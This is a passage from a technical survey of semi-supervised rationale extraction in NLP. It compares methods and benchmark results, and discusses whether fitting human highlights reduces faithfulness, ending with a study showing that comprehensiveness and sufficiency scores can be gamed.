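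$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e) = p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid e)$$

The last step assumes that the label depends only on the evidence. If so, a reader of the horror film review who knows that the film "lacks cohesion" would learn nothing more about the rating from the word "horror". The assumption is probably false for real reviews, since horror films generally get lower ratings, but a hard mask makes it true for the predictor, which can't read "horror".

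The trouble comes with texts that have a label but no highlight. Both factors contain $e$, so the system has to add up the probabilities over every possible highlight:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid e)$$

Training exactly on a text without a human highlight requires summing over every possible highlight. A six-word review has 64 of these, and a 300-word review has about $10^{90}$. A pipeline that trains both of its models on human highlights avoids this sum by ignoring the unhighlighted texts. Joint systems can use those texts, but only by sampling masks or relaxing them, which brings back the difficulties of label-only training.

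A system can also classify and then extract:

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid y, x)$$

This holds without any assumption. For a text with no highlight, the second factor adds up to one over all possible highlights and disappears. If the first $m$ texts are the highlighted ones, the log-likelihood is therefore

$$\ln L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(e_i \mid y_i, x_i)$$

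All $n$ labels train the classifier, all $m$ highlights train the selector, and nothing needs sampling. Pruthi and colleagues chose this approach.

This method loses the hard-mask guarantee because the classifier reads the whole text. In one example, Pruthi and colleagues ran the trained selector on the same film review once for each label. For "negative", it marked the newspaper critics' verdict that the film is "unfunny and dreadfully boring". For "positive", it marked "an enjoyable movie and a good time". They suggest that users compare the two selections when the classifier is unsure, which seems a sensible way to check a label. But because the selector can mark evidence for either label, its selection does not show why the classifier chose one of them.

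### Results with 5% of the texts highlighted

The classifier is BERT, and the selector is a conditional random field, a model that scores a whole sequence of keep-or-drop decisions at once. It scores each word using BERT's vector for that word, and it also scores each pair of neighbouring decisions, so it can learn to select unbroken phrases more often. In the full version, the selector has separate weights for each label, so "brilliant" can count towards selection in a positive review and against it in a negative one. The classifier and the selector share one BERT and train together, so the plentiful labels also improve the vectors that the selector uses.

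Pruthi and colleagues trained on 25,000 labelled film reviews and 1,200 reviews with highlights, fewer than 5% of the total. Their second task was to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles, with highlights for 5% of the training data. The table gives token F1 against human highlights as a percentage, averaged over five runs.

| System | Film reviews | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights, labels only | 27.7 | 27.4 |
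| Supervised attention | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| Selector trained on highlights without labels | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Selector and classifier trained together | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| The same, with weights for the predicted label | 46.3 | 41.2 |
| The same, with weights for the correct label | 46.8 | 45.0 |

Annotators highlighted roughly 7% to 9% of each film review, so a selector that kept the whole review would score about 14 to 17. Attention trained only on labels scores well above that, and 1,200 highlights add 15 to 19 points. The 25,000 labels matter less once there are highlights, raising the selector's score only from 42.6 to 45.4.

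Giving the selector the predicted label as input helped slightly on film reviews but not on propaganda, where the classifier made many mistakes. The correct label would have improved the propaganda results by 3.5 points. Sentences without propaganda have no highlighted words, so the correct label indicates whether there is anything to mark. A user would not have the correct label for a new text.

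Pruthi and colleagues also tested systems with a hard mask on the film reviews. The pipeline had a token F1 of 14.0, and the information-bottleneck selector scored 12.3 without highlights and 18.1 in its semi-supervised version. These scores are close to what a system would get by selecting the whole review, but token F1 puts these systems at a disadvantage because they select whole sentences and the highlights are phrases. Label accuracy is more informative, and the hard-mask systems classified between 76.9% and 85.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 93.2% for the system that reads everything. The pipeline was the least accurate, probably in part because it could not learn from the 25,000 reviews without highlights.

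With fewer than 100 highlighted film reviews, supervised attention did better than the new selector. BERT already has attention weights, so the highlights only have to adjust them, whereas the selector has to learn its weights from scratch. With more than 100 reviews, the selector did better. On propaganda, it did better at every training set size. The benefit of also training on labels shrank as the number of highlights grew.

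### A hard mask with a quarter of the highlights

Paranjape and colleagues kept the hard mask and gave their information-bottleneck selector human highlights for 25% of the training examples. The table compares the result with their label-only selector and with their rerun of the fully supervised pipeline. The last three columns give F1 for the label.

| Dataset | Token F1: labels only | Token F1: 25% of highlights | Token F1: pipeline, all highlights | Label: labels only | Label: 25% of highlights | Label: full text |
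|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 42.7 | 63.9 | 78.1 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| MultiRC | 24.9 | 54.0 | 41.2 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Movie Reviews | 27.5 | 28.2 | 16.2 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |
| BoolQ | 12.8 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 6.9 | 10.8 | 54.8 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 52.1 |

On MultiRC, agreement more than doubled, to far above the 29.1 that selecting the whole text would score. Predictions on FEVER and MultiRC became almost as good as those of a model that reads the whole text. On BoolQ, the highlights lowered label F1 by 1.8 points, although Paranjape and colleagues count it as a third such success. On Movie Reviews, agreement hardly changed and stayed below the whole-text score of 35.1.

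Beating the pipeline on MultiRC with a quarter of its highlights is less impressive than it looks, because the pipeline selects only one sentence and a MultiRC question has 2.3 evidence sentences on average. Even if the pipeline always picked a correct sentence, its recall would be only about 43%. On FEVER, where the evidence is one continuous passage, selecting a single sentence is much less of a handicap, and the pipeline stayed 14 points ahead.

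"A quarter" is also misleading for MultiRC, because about five candidate answers share each highlight. If Paranjape and colleagues drew a quarter of the examples at random, they would have missed all five answers to about 24% of the questions ($0.75^5$), so the selector would have trained on the highlights for roughly three quarters of them.

They report diminishing returns from highlighting more of the training data. But their curves plot label performance, so they don't show whether agreement levels off at the same point.

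The failure on Evidence Inference has little to do with the number of highlights. As with the label-only selector, about half of the passages the model reads contain no highlighted evidence. Those passages have no correct sentence to select, so the model learns nothing from them if the highlight loss only rewards marked sentences. The pipeline DeYoung and colleagues designed scores every sentence in the article and uses SciBERT.

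### Filling the gaps with an entailment model

Another option is to use the few human highlights to train a model that marks evidence in the remaining texts. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, did this with highlights for 10% of the training examples. They started from a DeBERTa model already trained on other datasets to label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

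Their method has three steps.

1. They turn the human highlights into training data for the entailment model. A highlighted sentence counts as implying a claim if the claim's label is "supported" and as contradicting it if the label is "refuted". Every unhighlighted sentence counts as neutral.
2. The tuned entailment model reads every sentence of every training text together with the claim. If its output agrees with the known label, the sentence becomes evidence.
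3. The selector trains on these machine-made marks, called pseudo-labels, and never sees a human highlight.

The second step follows this rule:

| Entailment model's output | Claim is supported | Claim is refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Implies the claim | Evidence | Not evidence |
| Contradicts the claim | Not evidence | Evidence |
| Neutral | Not evidence | Not evidence |

For example, one FEVER claim is that *Kung Fu Panda* made more than a million dollars on its opening day. A sentence reporting takings of $20.3 million implies the claim, and the claim is true, so the sentence counts as evidence. For questions with a true or false answer, the question and answer replace the claim.

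The table gives sentence-level F1 against human highlights. The last column shows how many sentences the selector with pseudo-labels kept, as a percentage of the number people highlighted.

| Dataset | Labels only | 10% of highlights plus pseudo-labels | All highlights | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 38.9 | 80.1 | 83.4 | 100% |
| MultiRC | 23.1 | 56.4 | 64.1 | 56.7% |
| BoolQ | 10.3 | 29.6 | 76.0 | 20% |

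FEVER suits the method well because deciding whether a sentence supports a claim is already an entailment problem. The method works less well on BoolQ, where each highlight is a paragraph and many of its sentences seem unrelated to the question when read alone, so the entailment model labels them neutral. The selector kept a fifth as many sentences as people did, which limits its recall to 20% and its F1 to about 33, even if every sentence it kept was correct. Its F1 of 29.6 is close to that limit, so the sentences it kept were probably good, but it kept far too few.

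The small set of human highlights was essential. When Yeo and colleagues skipped the tuning in the first step, agreement on MultiRC fell by 58.9%, roughly to the level of label-only training. The untuned model often selected a sentence as support because it shared a noun with the claim. Label performance fell by less than 10%, which is another case of a predictor doing nearly as well with much worse evidence.

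More highlights helped surprisingly little on MultiRC. Sentence F1 was 56.4 with 10% of the highlights, 57.9 with 25% and 58.0 with 50%, still six points below direct supervision. Judging each sentence alone seems to limit performance. Repeated highlights may also contribute, since a random 10% of MultiRC examples would already include highlights for about 40% of the questions.

Yeo and colleagues also reran the 25% version of the information-bottleneck selector. Their agreement score on MultiRC was 52.7, close to the published 54.0. On FEVER it was 38.4, far below the published 63.9 and slightly below their own label-only rerun. They score sentences while Paranjape and colleagues score tokens, but this difference probably doesn't explain a gap of 25 points on FEVER and only one on MultiRC. The large gain that Paranjape and colleagues report for FEVER is therefore uncertain, and so is the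 size of the new method's advantage over theirs.

The pseudo-labels made the selector harder to mislead on FEVER, but made little difference on MultiRC. In a test like that of Chen and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues added a misleading sentence to the start of each text. On FEVER, the selector kept this sentence in 32.3% of texts, compared with 54.6% for the fully supervised selector. Yeo and colleagues attribute this difference to the rule for pseudo-labels, which requires a sentence to agree with the label as well as resemble the claim. On MultiRC, the two selectors kept the misleading sentence at similar rates, 67.2% and 68.3%.

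The same rule creates a risk for faithfulness because pseudo-labels, unlike the human highlights in MultiRC, depend on the answer. If the entailment model recognised support more easily than contradiction, it would mark fewer sentences for false answers. A selector that learned this pattern could then reveal to the predictor that an answer is false by selecting very few sentences. Yeo and colleagues report no faithfulness scores because they consider such systems faithful by design. However, their selector and predictor share one encoder, so masking guarantees faithfulness only if that encoder processes the selected sentences again, on their own. Letting the entailment model adjust the predictor's output at test time raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points, but the label then also depended on a third model.

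### Evidence labels without any annotators

A system can even generate pseudo-labels without human highlights. In *A Self-Training Method for Machine Reading Comprehension with Soft Evidence Extraction*, Niu, Jiao and colleagues (2020) first train a question-answering model with attention over sentences, using only the answers as supervision. The model then marks the sentences with the most attention as evidence. The researchers add these marks to the training data only for questions where the model is confident about both the answer and the evidence, then train again and repeat.

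Niu and colleagues explain that without this filter, training a model on its own sampled output would teach it to stay as it is. The filter favours evidence that goes with correct answers. On yes/no questions from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a text, accuracy was 78.8% with answers alone, 80.5% with self-training and 82.0% with human evidence labels. Self-training thus gave about half the benefit of human evidence labels without requiring any.

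These figures measure answers, though, and a model's confidence is a poor test of its evidence. A film-review classifier that relies on the word "horror" may be confident and correct on most horror films. Self-training would then mark "horror" as evidence and train the model to attend to it even more. Human highlights add information the model doesn't already have, even if they cover only a tenth of the texts.

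### Half a percent of the highlights

Chan and colleagues tested how few human highlights their UNIREX system needs. They provided highlights for between 0.5% and 100% of the training examples in SST, a dataset of short film-review excerpts. At 0.5%, only a few dozen of the several thousand examples had highlights. To make sure these still influenced training, they included highlighted examples in every batch.

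With 0.5% of the highlights, agreement (AUPRC) was about 0.75. With all of them, it was 0.86 when the selector and predictor were separate language models and 0.83 when they shared one. Random scores get 0.45 on this dataset, so a few dozen highlights provided roughly three quarters of the improvement over random that the full set did. Results on CoS-E were similar.

Learning from a small number of highlights required a trainable selector. In another version, Chan and colleagues used highlights to train the classifier so that a standard gradient method would pick the words people mark. The method's agreement with human highlights rose only modestly as they added more, and never exceeded that of the same method without highlight training.

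SST is an easy case because the evidence in a one-sentence review is mostly words such as "dreadful" that a pretrained language model already associates with sentiment. A few examples are enough to teach it to mark them. The result may not carry over to MultiRC, where the evidence depends on the question and is spread over several sentences. UNIREX also has no hard mask, so its high agreement does not guarantee that the selected words determined the label.

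### What a highlight costs

In the ER-TEST experiments, Joshi and colleagues timed 178 Mechanical Turk workers on film-review sentences from SST.

| Task | Mean time per sentence |
|---|---|
| Choose the label | 141 seconds |
| Highlight the evidence for a given label | 110 seconds |
| Choose the label and highlight the evidence | 263 seconds |

Highlighting was quicker than labelling when workers were given the label. These workers also agreed more on what to highlight, with an overlap of 0.78 compared with 0.66 for those who chose the label themselves. Nine computer science students showed similar trends. Much of the time probably goes on reading the sentence, which both tasks require, so a highlight in a long clinical article would take far longer.

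These times help compare the percentages in this field. At 110 seconds each, a few dozen SST highlights take one worker an hour or two. The selector of Pruthi and colleagues overtakes supervised attention at 100 highlights, which would take about three hours if film reviews were as short as SST sentences. A quarter of FEVER's training claims is more than 20,000 highlights, which would take over 600 hours at the same rate.

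Joshi and colleagues then asked how best to use a fixed amount of annotation time. Starting with 1,000 labelled SST sentences, they either highlighted these sentences, added new labelled sentences, or added new sentences with both labels and highlights. They measured the accuracy of a full-text classifier on Amazon, Yelp and longer film reviews. Up to about five hours, highlighting the existing sentences raised accuracy most. Half an hour of highlighting (about 50 highlights) helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling (more than 1,800 new labels). The benefit then levelled off. With more time, adding new sentences with both labels and highlights raised accuracy more than adding new sentences with labels alone, even though each sentence took nearly twice as long.

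The experiment assumes 98 highlights or 77 labels per hour, about three times what one worker would manage at the measured speeds, so an "hour" seems to mean about three hours of one person's work. This doesn't affect the comparison between strategies. A more serious limitation is that Joshi and colleagues timed one set of annotators but trained on SST's existing highlights, which come from phrase ratings. They also measured only how well the classifier performed on unfamiliar reviews. No number of labels will produce a selector that agrees with people if, as on MultiRC, training on labels doesn't teach it to find the evidence.

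### Choosing which texts to highlight

When there is time to highlight only a few texts, some may be more useful to highlight than others. Joshi and colleagues compared five ways to choose 5% of the SST training examples for highlighting. One was random selection. The other four used a classifier trained without highlights and selected the examples where it was least or most confident in the correct label, or where its highest word-importance score was lowest or highest. If even the highest score is low, no word stands out, so a highlight should add the most information. The table gives accuracy in percent.

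| Highlighted examples | Amazon | Yelp | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| 5%, random | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| 5%, least confident | 90.7 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| 5%, most confident | 91.6 | 93.0 | 91.3 |
| 5%, lowest importance scores | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 5%, highest importance scores | 90.6 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
| All | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

Highlighting only the 5% of examples with the lowest importance scores worked about as well as highlighting everything, but the results with half of the examples highlighted make this hard to trust. Choosing half with the same strategy gave lower accuracy on all three datasets than choosing 5%, and choosing half at random did no better than using no highlights. Choosing the least confident half lowered accuracy to between 77% and 79%, with standard deviations of about 20 points or more between runs. It is hard to see why ten times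 as many highlights would reduce accuracy, so training was probably unstable, and an average over three runs can't separate a good choice of examples from luck.

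## Whether fitting human highlights costs faithfulness

Training on human highlights usually makes rationales more similar to the evidence people highlight (more plausible), but it may also make them describe the predictor less accurately (less faithful). The evidence is quite different for three claims that are easy to confuse: that greater plausibility must reduce faithfulness, that it often does, and that training for both at once prevents the loss.

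### The argument for a trade-off

The argument has three premises.

1. Predictors often rely on cues that people would not mark as evidence, such as "horror" in the film review.
2. A selector that reproduces human highlights leaves those cues out.
3. A faithful rationale includes the cues that the predictor relied on.

A selector trained on human highlights therefore misdescribes a predictor that reads the whole review and classifies it by the word "horror", and the more closely the selector imitates people, the more it misdescribes that predictor.

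The first premise isn't true of every predictor, though. Kaushik and colleagues found heavy reliance on such cues in a support vector machine and much less in BERT. If a predictor classifies by "lacks cohesion", the same selector is both plausible and faithful. The conflict between plausibility and faithfulness arises when a developer fits the selector to human highlights but leaves the predictor unchanged.

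The argument also assumes that the predictor stays the same, but a developer could train it to rely on the highlighted words. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, point out that this changes the model's reasoning, which could lower its accuracy.

How much accuracy is at risk depends on how much information the genre adds to the verdicts. Suppose 90% of reviews contain a clear verdict and the other 10% mix praise with criticism. A predictor that uses only the verdicts gets all the clear reviews right and guesses on the mixed ones, for an accuracy of 95%. If using the genre as well lets it get 70% of the mixed reviews right, accuracy rises to 97%. A system whose rationales are both plausible and faithful has to give up those two points. If the genre added no information, the system would give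 up nothing. On reviews where the link between genre and rating doesn't hold, ignoring the genre could raise accuracy.

A trade-off is therefore unavoidable only when a cue that people don't mark carries information that the marked words lack. In that case, a developer can't have the highest accuracy, full faithfulness and perfect agreement with people all at once.

### Where the cost goes behind a hard mask

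If the selector drops "horror", a predictor behind a hard mask never receives the word, so the rationale can't omit a word the predictor used. Fitting human highlights may lower accuracy instead of faithfulness.

Results from Chan and colleagues nearly isolate this effect. They paired a selector trained on highlights with two predictors, one that reads the full text and one, from a version of FRESH, that reads only the rationale. The two systems' agreement scores are identical to the last decimal on all five datasets, so they evidently used the same selector. The last column shows FRESH with rationales from a gradient method, which uses no highlights. Scores are accuracy for SST and CoS-E and F1 for the rest, in percent.

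| Dataset | Highlight-trained selector, predictor reads full text | Highlight-trained selector, predictor reads rationale only | Gradient-based rationale, predictor reads rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 94.9 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Movie Reviews | 95.8 | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| CoS-E | 64.1 | 20.4 | 24.8 |
| MultiRC | 69.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 | 73.4 | 72.9 |

With the highlight-trained selector, masking lowered the scores by 16 to 44 points. On SST, CoS-E and e-SNLI, the mask accounted for nearly all of this drop, since FRESH's accuracy was about as low without highlights. On Movie Reviews and MultiRC, switching to human-like rationales lowered the scores by a further 19 and 26 points, respectively.

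These losses are too large to come from forbidding a few cues. CoS-E has five answers per question, so 20.4% is about chance. On MultiRC, a predictor that gives every example the same label would get an F1 of about 36. Training seems to have failed on both. A supervised mask can lower accuracy a lot, but Carton and colleagues' best masked system was more accurate on MultiRC than BERT with the full text.

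A system can keep using the cue and still have high accuracy behind a mask, because the selector reads the whole text and can use "horror" to choose which phrase to pass on. In the example with mixed reviews, the predictor would then recover the two lost points, and every rationale would look like a human highlight. A faithfulness score calculated on the predictor alone would not reveal the selector's use of "horror".

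In a small user study by Chan and colleagues, one masked system's rationales looked right while its predictions were wrong. They showed five annotators 50 SST reviews with each system's rationale and asked which label the system had predicted. The annotators were right only 41% of the time for A2R, a select-then-predict system that Chan and colleagues had also trained on highlights. A2R labelled "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" positive, although its rationale resembled the human one. The sample may be unusual, since A2R classified 81% of the full test set correctly, which should have made its predictions easier to guess.

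### How UNIREX changes the predictor

For predictors that read the full text, Chan and colleagues' UNIREX tries to resolve the conflict by training for all three goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{highlight}}$$

The label loss and the highlight loss are the usual cross-entropies. The two in the middle, which together make up the faithfulness loss, turn the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores into training targets. Let $\ell(\cdot)$ be the predictor's cross-entropy for the correct label, $x$ the text, $r$ the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the text without it. Then

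$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m,\; \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus r)\big) + m$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m,\; \ell(r) - \ell(x)\big) + m$$

The margin $m$ sets a floor on the loss. Without it, training could keep lowering the loss by making the predictor ever more wrong on text without the rationale. Chan and colleagues use the correct label because the predicted one keeps changing during training. They calculate both losses for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

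The invented predictor from the discussion of erasure scores gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full horror film review. The probability falls to 0.85 without "lacks cohesion" and to 0.55 with only that phrase. It falls to 0.50 without "horror" and to 0.88 with only that word. With a margin of 1, the losses are as follows.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness loss | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
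| "lacks cohesion" | 0.94 | 1.49 |
| "horror" | 0.41 | 1.02 |

If the selector shows "lacks cohesion", training could reduce these losses by making it show "horror" instead, or by making the predictor depend on "lacks cohesion". The design determines which of these can happen. Choosing the top-scoring words is all-or-nothing, so gradients can't pass through it to the selector.

| Loss | Updates, with separate encoders | Updates, with a shared encoder |
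|---|---|---|
| Label | Predictor | Shared encoder and the predictor's output layer |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Predictor | Shared encoder and the predictor's output layer |
| Highlight | Selector | Shared encoder and the selector's output layer |

With separate encoders, then, the selector learns only from human highlights, and the faithfulness loss changes only the predictor, moving it towards the selector's choice. The agreement scores are consistent with this, since adding the faithfulness loss changed AUPRC by less than 1.5 points on every dataset. With a shared encoder, the faithfulness loss also changes the token vectors the selector uses, so it can influence the selection indirectly.

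UNIREX therefore builds a new classifier to fit a particular kind of explanation, rather than explaining an existing one. That is reasonable for a developer who will deploy the new classifier, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why the old one rejected someone's application.

### What UNIREX achieved

Chan and colleagues' ablation on SST compares sources of rationales. In the first four rows below, a fixed method ranks the words, and training can adapt only the predictor. The fourth method, integrated gradients, adds up the predictor's gradients at several steps between a blank input and the real one. The last row comes from their main results on the same dataset and uses no faithfulness loss.

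| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement (AUPRC) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.171 | 0.327 | 44.9 | 94.1 |
| Human highlights | 0.232 | 0.249 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Everything people did not highlight | 0.242 | 0.357 | 20.5 | 93.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 48.1 | 93.0 |
| Selector trained jointly, separate encoders | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
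| Selector trained jointly, shared encoder | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7 |
| Selector trained on highlights only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 84.4 | 94.9 |

The fixed methods show the predicted trade-off. Integrated gradients has better faithfulness scores than human highlights but far lower agreement with people. The jointly trained selectors seem to avoid this trade-off, with faithfulness scores at least as good as those of integrated gradients and much higher agreement with people.

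Surprisingly, a selector trained to imitate human highlights is more faithful than the highlights themselves. One likely reason is that the selector gives every word its own score, while highlights only mark words as in or out and so can't show which 1% or 5% matter most. Chance may also contribute to the difference in comprehensiveness, since the scores for human highlights and for the jointly trained selector with separate encoders have standard deviations of about 0.09 over three runs, as large as the difference between them. The difference in sufficiency is less likely to be due to chance.

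More worryingly, the table also shows that after training, removing the words that people did not highlight lowered the predictor's confidence as much as removing the highlighted words. A high comprehensiveness score may therefore show only that the predictor has learned to become less confident when any words are removed, although the poor sufficiency score for the unhighlighted words is some evidence against this explanation.

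The results on all five datasets show more clearly how common the trade-off is. The gradient columns below come from integrated gradients applied to an ordinary classifier trained without a faithfulness loss. "Joint" is the version with separate encoders.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: gradient | Highlights only | Joint | Sufficiency: gradient | Highlights only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
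| SST | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.319 | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.167 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.134 | 0.024 | 0.283 | 0.219 | 0.238 | 0.216 |
| CoS-E | 0.216 | 0.180 | 0.293 | 0.378 | 0.390 | 0.321 |
| MultiRC | 0.162 | 0.127 | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.322 | 0.165 |
| e-SNLI | 0.308 | 0.311 | 0.335 | 0.414 | 0.371 | 0.346 |

On Movie Reviews, CoS-E and MultiRC, the selector trained only on highlights did worse than the gradient method on both scores. In the extreme case, Movie Reviews, the selector matched human highlights almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 94.3, but removing the words it selected hardly affected the predictor. Film reviews repeat their verdicts, which makes any small deletion less damaging, but that doesn't fully explain the result because the gradient method scored higher on the same reviews. Averaged over the datasets, the highlights-only selector was the least faithful of all the systems that Chan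 and colleagues trained on highlights.

On SST and e-SNLI, the highlight-trained selector matched or slightly beat the gradient method, even though it was trained without any information about the predictor. However, the gradient method was a weak baseline because Chan and colleagues ran it with only three steps to save computing time. With 50 steps on SST, it reached 0.265 for comprehensiveness and 0.199 for sufficiency, well ahead of the highlight-trained selector and not far behind joint training. Fitting human highlights thus seems to often reduce faithfulness for predictors that read the full text, but e-SNLI may be an exception.

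Joint training improved both scores on all five datasets compared with highlights alone, though the gains on e-SNLI and in MultiRC's comprehensiveness are small. It also lowered the label score on every dataset, by between 0.3 points on e-SNLI and 2.4 on MultiRC. The drop is within the variation between runs on e-SNLI and Movie Reviews, but clearly exceeds it on SST and MultiRC. This pattern is what one would expect if the faithfulness loss makes the predictor stop using some useful cues.

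Chan and colleagues summarise their results in a composite score, on which UNIREX beats the strongest competitors by an average of 32.9%. For each measure, the worst method gets zero, the best gets one and the others fall in between. The composite weights faithfulness, plausibility and label performance equally. This scoring rewards some useless systems. On CoS-E, the highlight-trained A2R answered 20.9% of questions correctly, hardly better than chance. Removing its rationale changed its confidence by 0.001, and keeping only the rationale did not change it. A predictor that ignores its input would produce figures like these, yet A2R got 0.50 for faithfulness, slightly more than the jointly trained UNIREX.

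### Letting the selector change as well

UNIREX's selector can't learn directly from the faithfulness loss, so it can't move its selections towards the words that the predictor uses. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) uses the same losses as UNIREX and separate models for selector and predictor, but it estimates the missing gradient so that the faithfulness losses update both models.

It does so by selecting twice. First it picks the top-scoring words. Then it raises the score of every word whose selection would reduce the loss, lowers the score of every word whose selection increases it, and picks again. The estimated gradient is the difference between the two selections:

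$$\nabla_s \mathcal{L} \approx r(s + \epsilon) - r(s - \lambda \nabla_r \mathcal{L} + \epsilon)$$

Here $s$ holds the words' scores, $r(\cdot)$ marks the top-scoring words with ones, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the adjustment, which the method sets automatically. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would move the scores in the wrong direction.)

Suppose the selector may keep two words and scores "lacks" at 0.8, "cohesion" at 0.7 and "horror" at 0.6. If the faithfulness losses raise the score of "horror" to 0.9, the new selection is "horror" and "lacks". Ignoring the noise, the estimated gradient is −1 for "horror" and +1 for "cohesion". Gradient descent subtracts it, so the score of "horror" rises and that of "cohesion" falls, while the highlight loss pushes both scores the other way. UNIREX resolves this conflict by changing only the predictor,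 but here both the selector and the predictor can adjust.

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained the system on e-SNLI and also tested it on unfamiliar data: MNLI, HANS, and 50 MNLI pairs that they highlighted themselves. The table compares versions of the system trained with and without the faithfulness and highlight losses.

| Test set | Accuracy: without | With | Comprehensiveness: without | With | Sufficiency: without | With |
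|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.5% | 90.3% | 0.243 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.059 |
| MNLI | 74.7% | 74.1% | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.206 | 0.109 |
| HANS | 67.1% | 66.1% | 0.272 | 0.320 | 0.305 | 0.071 |
| 50 highlighted MNLI pairs | 76.0% | 78.0% | 0.224 | 0.315 | 0.249 | 0.100 |

Token F1 against human highlights rose from 0.25 to 0.79 on e-SNLI and from 0.20 to 0.62 on the 50 pairs. Plausibility and faithfulness scores thus both improved, inside and outside the training distribution, while accuracy fell by at most one point.

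The version without the extra losses is a weak baseline, though, because its AUPRC on e-SNLI was 0.21, while DeYoung and colleagues got 0.36 on the same dataset by ranking words at random. The results on unfamiliar data also lack a random baseline, and a random ranking can score well in that setting. When Chrysostomou and Aletras moved a classifier from musical-instrument reviews to grocery reviews, a random ranking got a normalised comprehensiveness score of 0.27, higher than the 0.22 for attention weights. Without a random ranking for each version of REFER, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better selections and how much from a predictor that reacts more strongly to any deletion.

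The rationales were also less informative when the system was wrong. On e-SNLI, the sufficiency score was 0.05 for correct predictions and 0.16 for incorrect ones. Token F1 was still 0.70 for the incorrect ones, so the system selected much of what people highlighted to support the correct label while predicting a different one. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini conclude that the predictor doesn't rely strongly on those words when it errs. The comprehensiveness score supports this only weakly, since it fell only from 0.33 to 0.31.

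On CoS-E, the trade-off persisted.

| Losses added to the label loss | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 with highlights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.38 | 63.2% |
| Highlights only | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.70 | 61.4% |
| Both | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.69 | 64.2% |

Adding the highlight loss to the faithfulness losses greatly raised agreement with the human highlights but more than halved comprehensiveness. The version trained with both kinds of loss had even lower comprehensiveness than the one trained on highlights alone. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also tried nine combinations of loss weights and found a slight inverse relation between plausibility and faithfulness, with a ceiling that their system could not pass. They claim a 3% improvement over earlier systems on CoS-E in their abstract, but in their table the version with both kinds of loss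 scores slightly lower than UNIREX on the composite measure, at 0.808 against 0.813.

They also varied the share of training texts with highlights from 0.1% to 100%. More highlights tended to lower task performance, but the number of highlights had no clear relation to faithfulness.

### Faithfulness scores as training targets

UNIREX and REFER are both trained on the scores that then serve as evidence of their faithfulness. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can become very poor measures when this happens.

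The researchers exploit the fact that erased text looks different from ordinary text. They train a detector to recognise three kinds of input and then wrap it around an ordinary predictor:

1. If the input is an intact text, the wrapper returns the predictor's usual output.
2. If it contains only a rationale, the wrapper returns the matching label with a probability of 1.
3. If it is a text with its rationale removed, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 0.

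A predictor might give the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 when the rationale is missing. Its comprehensiveness score is then 0.3. The wrapper changes the second probability to 0, which raises the score to 0.7, the highest possible for this prediction. The user gets the same label and rationale as before.

The table shows the results on Movie Reviews, where label F1 was 92.4 with and without the wrapper. Lower sufficiency scores are better, and a negative score means the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text.

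| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | With wrapper | Sufficiency: ordinary | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored far better than LIME did without it. Sufficiency improved less because it had little room to improve. The ordinary predictor's confidence already averaged 86% when given only the rationale, and 78% when given the rest of the text.

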